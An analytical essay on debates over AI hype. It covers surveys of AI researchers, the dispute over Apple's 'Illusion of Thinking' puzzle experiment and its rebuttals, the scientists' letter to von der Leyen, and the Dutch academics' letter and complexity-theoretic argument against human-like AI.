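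The chapter also uses the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", a curve that rises to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into disillusionment and climbs to a plateau where the technology is useful. In November 2024 Gartner estimated that generative AI had just passed the peak. Brooks told Gizmodo that the curve has fitted so many fields that people should be cautious about claims of what is coming "any second now". That is a fair reason for caution, but the curve describes expectations, which can fall while a technology improves quickly, so it cannot show how capable LLMs will become.

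### How many people doubted the public picture

Among those who answered, 47 per cent disagreed and 32 per cent strongly disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches the reality of research and development, which gives the 79 per cent quoted in news reports. But only 36 per cent of the 475 respondents, about 171 people, answered this section, so the 79 per cent represents about 135 people, or 28 per cent of everyone who took the survey. Researchers who were annoyed by hype had more reason to answer, so the share in the whole sample is probably below 79 per cent. *AI Perception vs. Reality* itself warns readers about this bias. The share is very unlikely to be as low as 28 per cent, since that would require that nobody who skipped the section disagreed.

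The next question, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", presupposed both a mismatch and harm, so the fifth of respondents who had not reported a mismatch had no suitable answer. Seventy-four per cent replied that hype drives the directions of research, 12 per cent that theoretical work suffers, and 4 per cent that fewer students want academic careers. It would have been fairer to ask first whether hype affects research at all. Michael and colleagues worded a related point more neutrally in their 2022 survey, in which 74 per cent agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field's direction. Blaming hype also overlooks researchers' part in creating it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* traces some inflated claims to failures in researchers' testing and to badly constructed data sets.

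The survey also had no question on whether people overrate or underrate AI. The chapter treats the 79 per cent as people who think AI is overrated, and this is probably right for most of them, since 78 per cent wanted a community effort to "counter the hype" by checking claims. But Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who chaired the panel's chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags "about a year or two behind the technology". Someone with Kautz's opinion could also have answered that perception does not match reality.

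Respondents liked most of the proposed remedies. Eighty-seven per cent wanted to educate the press, investors and the public about the variety of AI techniques, and 74 per cent wanted recorded public debates. AAAI has since held some. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a discussion of AGI between Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, and Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, introduces one on perception and reality with Brooks, Thomas Dietterich, Gary Marcus and Peter Stone. A public record of predictions, which members would check regularly, was less popular. The chapter reports 59 per cent support for it, although the two figures that should make up this total, 40 and 29, add up to 69. Such a record would probably do more than debates to show which people, including critics, had been wrong.

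### The UCL survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), reports a much larger survey. They object to earlier surveys that asked researchers for predictions, such as one in 2023 that asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. They think this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They prefer surveys that ask scientists to reflect on their own field, and cite AAAI's finding that 77 per cent put systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI.

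O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. Some 7,600 began the survey, which gives the reported response rate of 7.6 per cent, but the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. Random invitations are better than advertising through Twitter, but with so few replies the respondents may still differ from those who did not reply. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

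The main question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with some answers in more than one. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Hype was the chief worry of 5.1 per cent, roughly 190 people, and 3.4 per cent worried most about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover.

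O'Donovan and colleagues offer the figure for existential risk as a "corrective" to the attention such risks receive. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question asked for only one worry. A respondent who took extinction seriously but feared fraud more would not be counted. The coders also kept separate categories for "alignment and control" (whether AI will follow human values and accept human control), advanced AI and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these come to about 10 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers fall into two categories. The figure for hype also depends on the categories. It would roughly double if it included the 5.4 per cent whose main worry was that the public misunderstands AI, one of whom complained that people fail to see that current AI is "not intelligent".

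Of the 51 per cent of respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable, only 2 per cent named hype as their chief worry, against 10 per cent of those who did not agree. This makes sense, because people who expect AGI will not regard predictions of it as exaggeration. Researchers in firms were also more likely to name hype than those elsewhere, by 7 per cent to 4. The difference is small, but it goes against the idea that companies produce hype and only academics resent it. People who work on a product may be the first to notice when its advertising exaggerates.

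Eighty-seven per cent of the respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks greater. In an Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the old idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people one step removed from a technology are more certain about it than those who work on it. The variety of the respondents' worries fits this idea, but the comparison with the public does not fit it well, since the public is further from the technology and was less positive about it. The idea may still hold for executives and politicians, whom the survey did not cover.

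### AI as a "normal" technology

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that AI researchers see AI as "normal" in the sense used by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Both criticise hype but, unlike Bender, think LLMs are a real advance. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) distinguishes generative AI, which produces text or images, from predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They argue that predictive AI often fails, and may never work well, because people's lives depend on chance and on circumstances that no data set records. They consider generative AI useful, though companies oversell it and people misuse it. *AI Perception vs. Reality* borrows the book's analogy for the confusion caused by calling all of this "AI". If the only word for bicycles, rockets and container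 ships were "vehicle", almost any statement about what vehicles can do would be false for most of them.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing a method, such as a better LLM, from building products with it, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve quickly, but a hospital still has to test a product, train its staff and decide who is liable for errors. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that assume a sudden superintelligence, such as restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, and would rather make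 society better able to withstand accidents and misuse.

People who expect faster change reply that software spreads through computers and phones people already own, whereas electricity needed wires and new factories. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many people try a chatbot without relying on it for much of their work, so the number of users overstates how far the technology has spread. Another objection seems harder to answer: a capable enough agent could do some of the adapting that they expect people and organisations to do, for instance by rewriting a company's old software to connect to new tools. An AI company can also use its own models in its research without waiting for any hospital to adopt them. If this speeds up the development of new models, dangerous abilities could appear well before most of the economy has changed.

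Better test scores cannot refute the essay, because its thesis is consistent with methods improving quickly. A rapid change in how most people work would count against it. The UCL survey provides little evidence for or against the thesis, because it recorded what researchers worried about in 2024, not how fast organisations adopt AI.

### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

Researchers took the argument about AGI to the European Union in November 2025. On 20 May that year, European Commission President von der Leyen had complained at the EU's annual budget conference that 90 per cent of the budget is allocated in advance, which leaves too little for surprises (von der Leyen 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). Her examples included AI, floods and heatwaves. When officials negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach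 human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected this "already next year". She concluded that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter on 10 November asking her to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America. A week later the number had passed 200, according to two signatories, Kris Shrishak of the Council and Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, who had also contributed to the AAAI report. On an internet forum, a commenter called Lapra replied to another user's selection of names with a list that included Alex Hanna and several professors of AI and cognitive science.

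The scientists' letter calls the Commission President's claim about AI "unscientific and inaccurate", as quoted in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025). The signatories had learned from documents the Commission disclosed after a lengthy process that the claim rested on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They call these "marketing statements" and say that repeating them without independent checks damages Europe's credibility. The letter accuses the Commission of weakening its own ability to regulate AI companies (The National, 2025). According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the letter also asks the Commission to evaluate the marketing claims of AI products diligently and to seek impartial scientific evidence. A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was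 not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested.

The complaint about sources is well founded. All three executives profit when governments expect rapid progress, and the Commission could have consulted researchers without a stake in the answer. In its reply, the Commission also retreated from the speech, which had given a date. But the signatories were premature in 2025 to call a forecast about 2026 "inaccurate". They asked for "empirical evidence and formal proof", but a forecast cannot be formally proved. In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the forecast came true in that subject at least. Human reasoning covers much more than mathematics, and von der Leyen did not say which kinds she meant. Her argument for a flexible budget required only that AI change quickly and unpredictably, as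 it has.

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) describe the harm they think such speculation does. The Commission refers to a coming leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" in its plan for AI, and in another strategy it tells organisations to consider AI as a potential solution whenever they make strategic decisions. Its own generative AI project will cost about 7 million euros over three years and runs on cloud services for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly 200 million euros between 2020 and 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, although data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. These expenses and demands on electricity are real, but few of them can be traced to a belief in AGI. The Commission would need cloud services anyway, and a government that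 expected only modest improvements in chatbots might still build data centres. The objection to the "AI first" rule for organisations is stronger, because the rule favours one tool before anyone has studied the problem.

### The scaling forecast in late 2026

People still quote the 76 per cent as the opinion of AI experts, but the respondents formed that opinion when the technology was quite different. AAAI prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The UCL paper dates from March 2026, but its respondents answered before OpenAI had released the first reasoning model. Bowman's rule that reports of failures should state which models they concern ought to apply to opinion surveys too.

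Whether the forecast has held up depends on what respondents meant by "current AI approaches". If they meant only larger models and more text, the forecast remains untested, because companies also began to reward models for correct answers and to let them use tools. If they meant any system built around an LLM, the mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against the forecast, but not proof, because answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check and AGI would also have to do work that is harder to check. In the AAAI survey, nearly 62 per cent of those who answered the questions on reasoning also thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning programs that follow explicit logical rules. AI systems now use proof-checking programs, which are symbolic, so these respondents could claim to have been partly right.

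Half of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of grammar. That view is hard to reconcile with chatbots that now translate, summarise and answer questions without any such representations designed by a linguist. Other predictions from the survey are still open. Sixty-one per cent expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to take clear inspiration from recent linguistics or cognitive science, and 30 per cent expected funding and jobs in the field to fall to half their peak or less by 2032.

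## "The Illusion of Thinking": an experiment used as evidence against the claims

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published an experiment that seemed to show the limits of LLMs. They gave puzzles to reasoning models, the LLMs that write out intermediate steps before answering, and the models almost never solved puzzles past a certain size. Critics of AI hype cited the result within days. Other researchers found mistakes in the experiment, and the best-known reply turned out to be a joke that its author had written with a chatbot.

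### Four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) doubt mathematics tests because problems and solutions circulate on the web, so a model may have seen them in training. The models they tested did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American competition for school students, than on the 2024 edition, although the students did better on the later one, perhaps because the models had seen the 2024 problems. They therefore turned to puzzles, where they could raise the difficulty one piece at a time and check every move with a program.

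In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Checkers Jumping starts with red pieces at one end of a row, blue pieces at the other and one gap between them, and the player must swap the colours by sliding and jumping pieces forward. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks lettered blocks in a given order.

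Shojaee and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and compared R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with DeepSeek's ordinary model V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, without tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. An attempt failed if it included a single illegal move.

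On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on larger ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote out longer reasoning, up to about the size at which they began to fail. Beyond that they wrote less, although they usually had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In their limitations section, they call the puzzles a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

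### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, since following a solution should be easier than working one out. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. Hongsup Shin (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a write-up for a machine-learning journal club in Austin, Texas, compares this to a loop in a computer program that works on the first pass and fails on the hundredth, which no programmer would accept. Shin also points out that the prompt used the word "can", so the models were not required to use the method.

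Some critics replied that the models had surely memorised such a famous method already, so supplying it added nothing. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the test on Checkers Jumping, which models probably know less well, and again supplying a method did not help. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the procedure they supplied for Checkers Jumping is a search that tries the possible moves in turn and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it faithfully would still have to find the solution by trial and error. Only the Tower of Hanoi result supports the claim that the models could not carry out a known method.

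### How many disks fit

The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The models had to write each move as three numbers, for the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Alex Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates about 10 tokens per move. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but thirteen disks exceed it with 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens.

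The first version of Apple's paper included Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. A model limited to 64,000 tokens could not fit the solutions to these, however well it reasoned, and the revised version omits them. The prompt also asked models to write the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that wrote the list once there and once in its answer would need twice as many tokens, and could solve puzzles with at most 11 disks.

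Accuracy fell well before that. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of towers with eight disks and collapsed at nine. Claude solved fewer than 80 per cent with seven disks and hardly any with eight, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a post for the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine. On eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, when the list was only about 500 tokens long. A follow-up that used only the Tower of Hanoi, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), set the limit at 30,000 tokens, and no model reached it. So the limit accounts for the failures on the tallest towers but not for the collapse at eight disks.

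### The joke reply

Lawsen's paper, dated 10 June 2025, was the most popular rebuttal. It originally listed "C. Opus", meaning Anthropic's Claude Opus, as first author. The preprint site does not allow AI authors, so Claude's name was removed, but Lawsen wrote in a note in the revised version that Claude had done enough to deserve first authorship. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* presented the paper as a serious contribution.

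Lawsen soon explained that the paper was a joke. The Decoder reports that he said it was full of errors and found its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes him as saying that he had meant it as "obvious satire", but a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about that quality. Shin's journal club still discussed the paper as the work of Anthropic researchers in November 2025, and Shin published a correction six days later.

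The worst error in the rebuttal's first version was to assume that a model writes out the complete list of moves again at every step of its reasoning. On that assumption, the text grows with the square of the number of moves, to about 5 × (2^n)² tokens for n disks, and a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only six or seven disks. Accuracy fell at almost exactly that point, which made the rebuttal look much stronger than it was. Readers objected that models do not write this way, and the revised version drops the assumption. It accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that the models choose to stop early, quoting one that broke off a Tower of Hanoi answer "to avoid making this too long".

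Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would solve the tower with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, though he says he ran too few trials for good statistics. The test shows that the models know the method, which Apple's researchers had never denied. They say the standard solutions are probably in the training data.

Some of the points in the joke were correct. The original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid solution, although the checking program accepted both. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest. Lawsen's point about River Crossing was also correct, and more damaging. Marcus emphasized the hoax in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* but did not mention River Crossing there.

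### Puzzles without a solution

Apple's paper says that the boat held three people whenever there were more than three pairs of actors and agents. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat of that size. In the first version, the team nevertheless tested such groups and counted every attempt as a failure. A reader suggested that the team might have used a four-person boat for these cases, as a phrase in the original appendix seemed to imply, in which case only the description would be wrong. The revised version limits the test to fewer than six pairs. It explains that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" beyond that point, which is an odd description because the puzzle has no solution there.

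Shojaee and colleagues maintain that their finding stands, because their models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and three pairs need only 11 crossings. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a Spanish team, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), then repeated the test with a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it only solvable versions, ten times each. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Apple used for three pairs, or with a four-person boat, even with 100 pairs. It struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work.

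The puzzle with 100 pairs needs only a simple routine. With a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. Still, the result shows that the model could keep up such a routine for nearly 200 moves without a mistake. The failures that Apple reported on River Crossing therefore depended on the particular models and on impossible cases, and they are poor evidence of a general limit.

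The Tower of Hanoi results held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the length of the answer caused the failures by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress. The numbers are rough because they come from one model and ten attempts per size, but they count against Lawsen's suggestion that models fail because they decline to write long answers.

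### Small errors and steep curves

Part of the collapse may come from the way the experimenters scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability p, whatever the height of the tower. Its chance of a perfect list for n disks is then p raised to the power 2^n − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at one height would succeed about 81 per cent of the time with one more disk, and then 66, 43, 18 and 3 per cent as further disks are added. On a graph this looks like a sharp drop, though the model is no worse at making a single move. R1's 18.2 per cent on eight disks implies about 99.3 per cent accuracy per move and about 3 per cent success on nine disks, which could easily show up as zero in 25 attempts.

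*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this kind of explanation. Models were asked for varying numbers of opening moves for a ten-disk tower, with the disk labels shuffled so that they could not recite a memorised answer. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, as Apple had found, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain Apple's data, however. Claude solved nearly 80 per cent of seven-disk towers, so at a constant rate it should have solved about 60 per cent of those with eight, but it solved hardly any. Claude also sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, whereas a constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same place in both. So the models seem to have handled taller towers worse from the start, in addition to accumulating slips. Shojaee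 and colleagues also reran R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens, and it still collapsed at eight disks, so that randomness was not the main cause.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University had made a similar argument about apparent gains in ability. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", such as multiplying numbers, that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. The Stanford team argued that most of these jumps resulted from the choice of metric, which often gave no credit for an answer with a single digit wrong. When they measured how close the answers were, the same models improved gradually with size. Apple's accuracy score is also all-or-nothing. That is a fair way to measure whether a model solved the puzzle, since a list with one illegal move does not solve it, but a steep drop in such a score is weak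 evidence that the model has hit a barrier.

### Marcus, Kambhampati and their opponents

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since 1998 that neural networks, the family of programs that includes LLMs, generalise well only to cases that resemble their training data. He called Apple's paper "pretty devastating" and thought the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "truly remote". In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* he says that more than 150,000 people read his post. The Guardian ran a version of it under a headline about "puzzles a child can do". Others went further. VentureBeat quotes Ruben Hassid, creator of an AI tool for writing LinkedIn posts, as saying Apple had "just proved" that such models "don't actually reason at all". Four puzzles cannot prove that, and the claim is hype by the definition critics apply to companies.

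The comparison with a child is weak too. Apple tested no people, and Marcus concedes that many would go wrong with eight disks. He answers that people invented computers to do long, tedious work without mistakes, and that AGI should also do it. That is reasonable to ask of a product, but it concerns reliability, and a person who slips at move 150 may still understand the puzzle. He replies more convincingly to the objection that bigger models might succeed, arguing that nobody can say in advance which model is big enough for which task. A user who sees a model manage six disks therefore cannot be sure it will manage eight.

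Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, had reported similar failures in OpenAI's o1 before Apple's paper appeared. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" or "thinking", because the words suggest that the text shows how the model reached its answer. Both sides of the Apple dispute used language open to this objection. When the intermediate text became shorter on hard puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues called it a reduction in "reasoning effort", while Lawsen wrote of a decision to stop. The measurements show only that the models wrote less. Kambhampati took a milder view of the consequences than Marcus, and told him that the lack of a reliable algorithm was "not a complete deal killer" for using the models.

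Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reproduced some of the results before writing *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). Chan judged Apple's paper sloppy and its claims excessive, though no more so than the average machine-learning conference submission, and placed it among some sixty years of arguments that neural networks have fundamental limits. His main objection is that the paper tests an LLM alone, while people use LLMs with tools. A model with a simple code interpreter can write and run a program to solve the 15-disk tower. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, three researchers at the drug company Pfizer, make a similar case in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025) and call the cliff an "agentic gap".

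Marcus regards solutions by code as a "huge win" for his view that AI needs explicit symbolic rules as well as neural networks. He may be right, but he concedes much of the practical argument, since a company can supply the symbolic part by letting its chatbot run programs. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools with the example of a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands. The ban makes sense for studying what a model can do unaided, but it makes the results weak evidence about the products people use.

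Programmers who commented were less excited. Simon Willison (2025), who uses LLMs, wrote in a note on Marcus's "Seven replies" that "The Illusion of Thinking" seemed a more thorough version of the trick questions that expose the models' failings. Sean Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, dislikes the paper even though he does not believe language models are on the path to superintelligence.

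### The puzzles in 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) extends the set of puzzles to nine and again describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. The models it tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then more than a year old, and 2025 models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot. It therefore adds to the evidence about the generation that Apple tested, but it does not show how many disks the strongest models of late 2026 can manage.

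*LEAD* (2026) treats the failures as a problem to fix. It gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping and compares ways of carrying it out, including one in which the model sees only the current position and makes a single move. This distinguishes more cleanly between following a method and finding one than Apple's Checkers Jumping test did, because the strategy, unlike Apple's, tells the model what to do next.

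Apple's most durable finding is that the reasoning models of 2025 made mistakes in long sequences of simple steps, even when they were given the method and were far below their output limits. Its suggestion of a fundamental barrier to reasoning has held up much less well, since AI systems solved mathematical problems in 2026 that required longer and less familiar arguments than the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. Unlike the models Apple tested, these systems could check their work with other programs. For jobs that require applying the same rule hundreds of times, such as sorting a long list of records, it is safer to have a chatbot write a program, and to test that program, than to have the chatbot do the work itself.

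## The Dutch open letter against uncritical adoption in universities

In June 2025, a group of academics in the Netherlands asked in an open letter whether universities should use LLMs at all. The letter includes some claims about what the models can do, but its objections mainly concern students' learning, companies' money and the freedom of staff to refuse to use LLMs. Better models would resolve few of these. Three of the signatories had published what they regard as a mathematical proof that nobody can build a human-like AI by training it on data.

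### Five demands

*Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, dated 27 June 2025, is addressed to the boards of Dutch universities and universities of applied sciences. Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, computational cognitive scientists at Radboud University in Nijmegen, head the list of 31 initial signatories. Several of the others work in AI or computer science departments, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

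The open letter asks universities to keep AI out of the software that staff and students use, and to ban it in student assignments just as they ban essay mills, businesses that write essays for money. It also asks them to stop repeating the industry's claims, and to protect the freedom of staff to apply these principles in their classrooms, in their research and on their work computers. Debate about AI, it says, should be free of industry funding, and "reasoned resistance must always be an option". Elsewhere, it calls for universities to reconsider their direct financial ties with AI companies.

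The letter's main argument is about the purpose of a degree. Students write essays to learn to think through a problem that nobody has solved for them. The essay itself is of little use to anyone, so a chatbot that writes it in seconds saves no useful work. This objection gets stronger as models improve, because students can hand over more of the thinking and teachers are less likely to notice.

The claims about capability are weaker. The signatories write that the models' output is "accidentally true" at best and generally comes without citations. By mid-2025 several chatbots could search the web and link to what they found. A program that answers most exam questions correctly isn't right by accident in the ordinary sense, even if, as the Glasgow philosophers hold, it is indifferent to truth. The signatories also call the models "not only useless to us, but also harmful". "Useless" is underclaiming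 in Bowman's sense, and it weakens the letter because a single colleague with a good use for a chatbot can refute that claim.

### Vocabulary and principles

In September 2025, Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025) turned the letter into an eighteen-author position paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, which the journal *Digital Culture & Education* published in May 2026. They complain that Microsoft bundled chatbots with Office without asking staff or students, and that universities do not treat rejecting AI as a valid position.

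In the published version, Guest and colleagues argue that phrases such as "generative AI" impede scholarly discussion because they are meant to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny. Bender and the AAAI panel had also complained that the word "AI" covers very different things. The suggestion that the confusion is deliberate is harder to accept. Companies benefit from the vagueness but did not invent it. Four researchers introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal, and "generative model" was an ordinary term in statistics long before ChatGPT.

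The paper also rejects the idea that the present wave of hype is unique. In *70 years of AI hype* (2025), a blogger at the University of Virginia was most struck by the paper's quotations, some of them decades old, which could have come from this year's advertising. They are good evidence that promoters repeat themselves, but they do not show whether the promoters are wrong this time.

The paper's most practical part applies five principles from the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity. Honesty means disclosing any use of AI and making no unfounded claims about it. Scrupulousness means using only products validated for the specific scientific task. Transparency requires the technology to be open source and its results reproducible. Independence means keeping companies' agendas from biasing the research, and responsibility means avoiding products that harm people, animals or the environment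 or that break the law.

A researcher who followed these rules strictly could not use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their makers keep the code secret and regularly replace the models. The open-source requirement would also exclude much commercial software, including some statistics packages that universities have used for decades. A model that anyone can download and run on a university's own computers would come closer to meeting the transparency requirement, so that part of the objection depends on which model a researcher chooses.

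### A proof about human-like AI

Before the letter, Guest, van Rooij and Ronald de Haan, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam who also signed it, had argued mathematically against the industry's promises. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) aim to refute the claim that AGI is inevitable and close. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program could in principle behave as people do, and ask whether an engineer could find that program in a realistic time.

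They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has unlimited error-free data on how people behave and may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data is a pair (s, b), a situation and what a person did in it, drawn from a distribution D. The engineer can describe each situation in at most n binary digits. For every situation, some set of behaviours B_s, out of all possible behaviours B, counts as human-like. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

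Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If five of a hundred possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method also does not have to succeed every time it runs. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set a very low bar, reasoning that if Ingenia cannot clear it, real engineers with messier data certainly cannot.

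They then prove that no method can do this in tractable time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The time needed to solve an intractable problem typically grows exponentially, so a moderately large case would take longer than the age of the universe. The proof relies on an abstract problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw as many pairs (x, y) as needed, where y is 0 or 1. The solver knows that either some short, fast program always predicts y from x or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must find out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that this is intractable, given standard assumptions.

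Suppose Ingenia did have a fast method. The solver could give it the pairs from the puzzle, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour. If a perfect program exists, the method will, after enough runs, return a program that beats the coin; otherwise, nothing it returns can. By testing the returned programs on fresh pairs, the solver would quickly learn whether a perfect program exists. Hirahara showed that this is impossible, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

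Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They extend this to single abilities such as language or reasoning, because each must also cope with an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, since fitting the pieces together would amount to solving the same intractable problem. In their view, the many people who find chatbots strikingly human have not tested them critically enough. This claim depends on their theorem applying to human behaviour. If it does not, a model's success on a demanding test is ordinary evidence of its abilities.

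### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the theorem does not apply because the letter D changes its meaning halfway through. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, Ingenia's method has to learn from whatever pairs the puzzle supplies, and these can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. The proof therefore rules out a fast method that learns every such pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s, roughly speaking, that no such method exists. A method that learned only human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's pairs without producing a contradiction.

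He supports this by applying the proof to another task. If "the label of a photograph in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, replaces "what a person did", every step still holds, so the proof implies that learning to label the photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same argument would also imply that no program could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, a trivial task.

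Learning works in such cases because the data have structure. Photographs contain edges that make up objects, and a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess. Engineers choose designs that suit the structure, such as the convolutional networks that first did well on ImageNet, and a well-chosen design can succeed where a blind search would take too long. Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that Ingenia's problem is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one. Perfect data make Ingenia's problem easier, but arbitrary patterns may make it harder.

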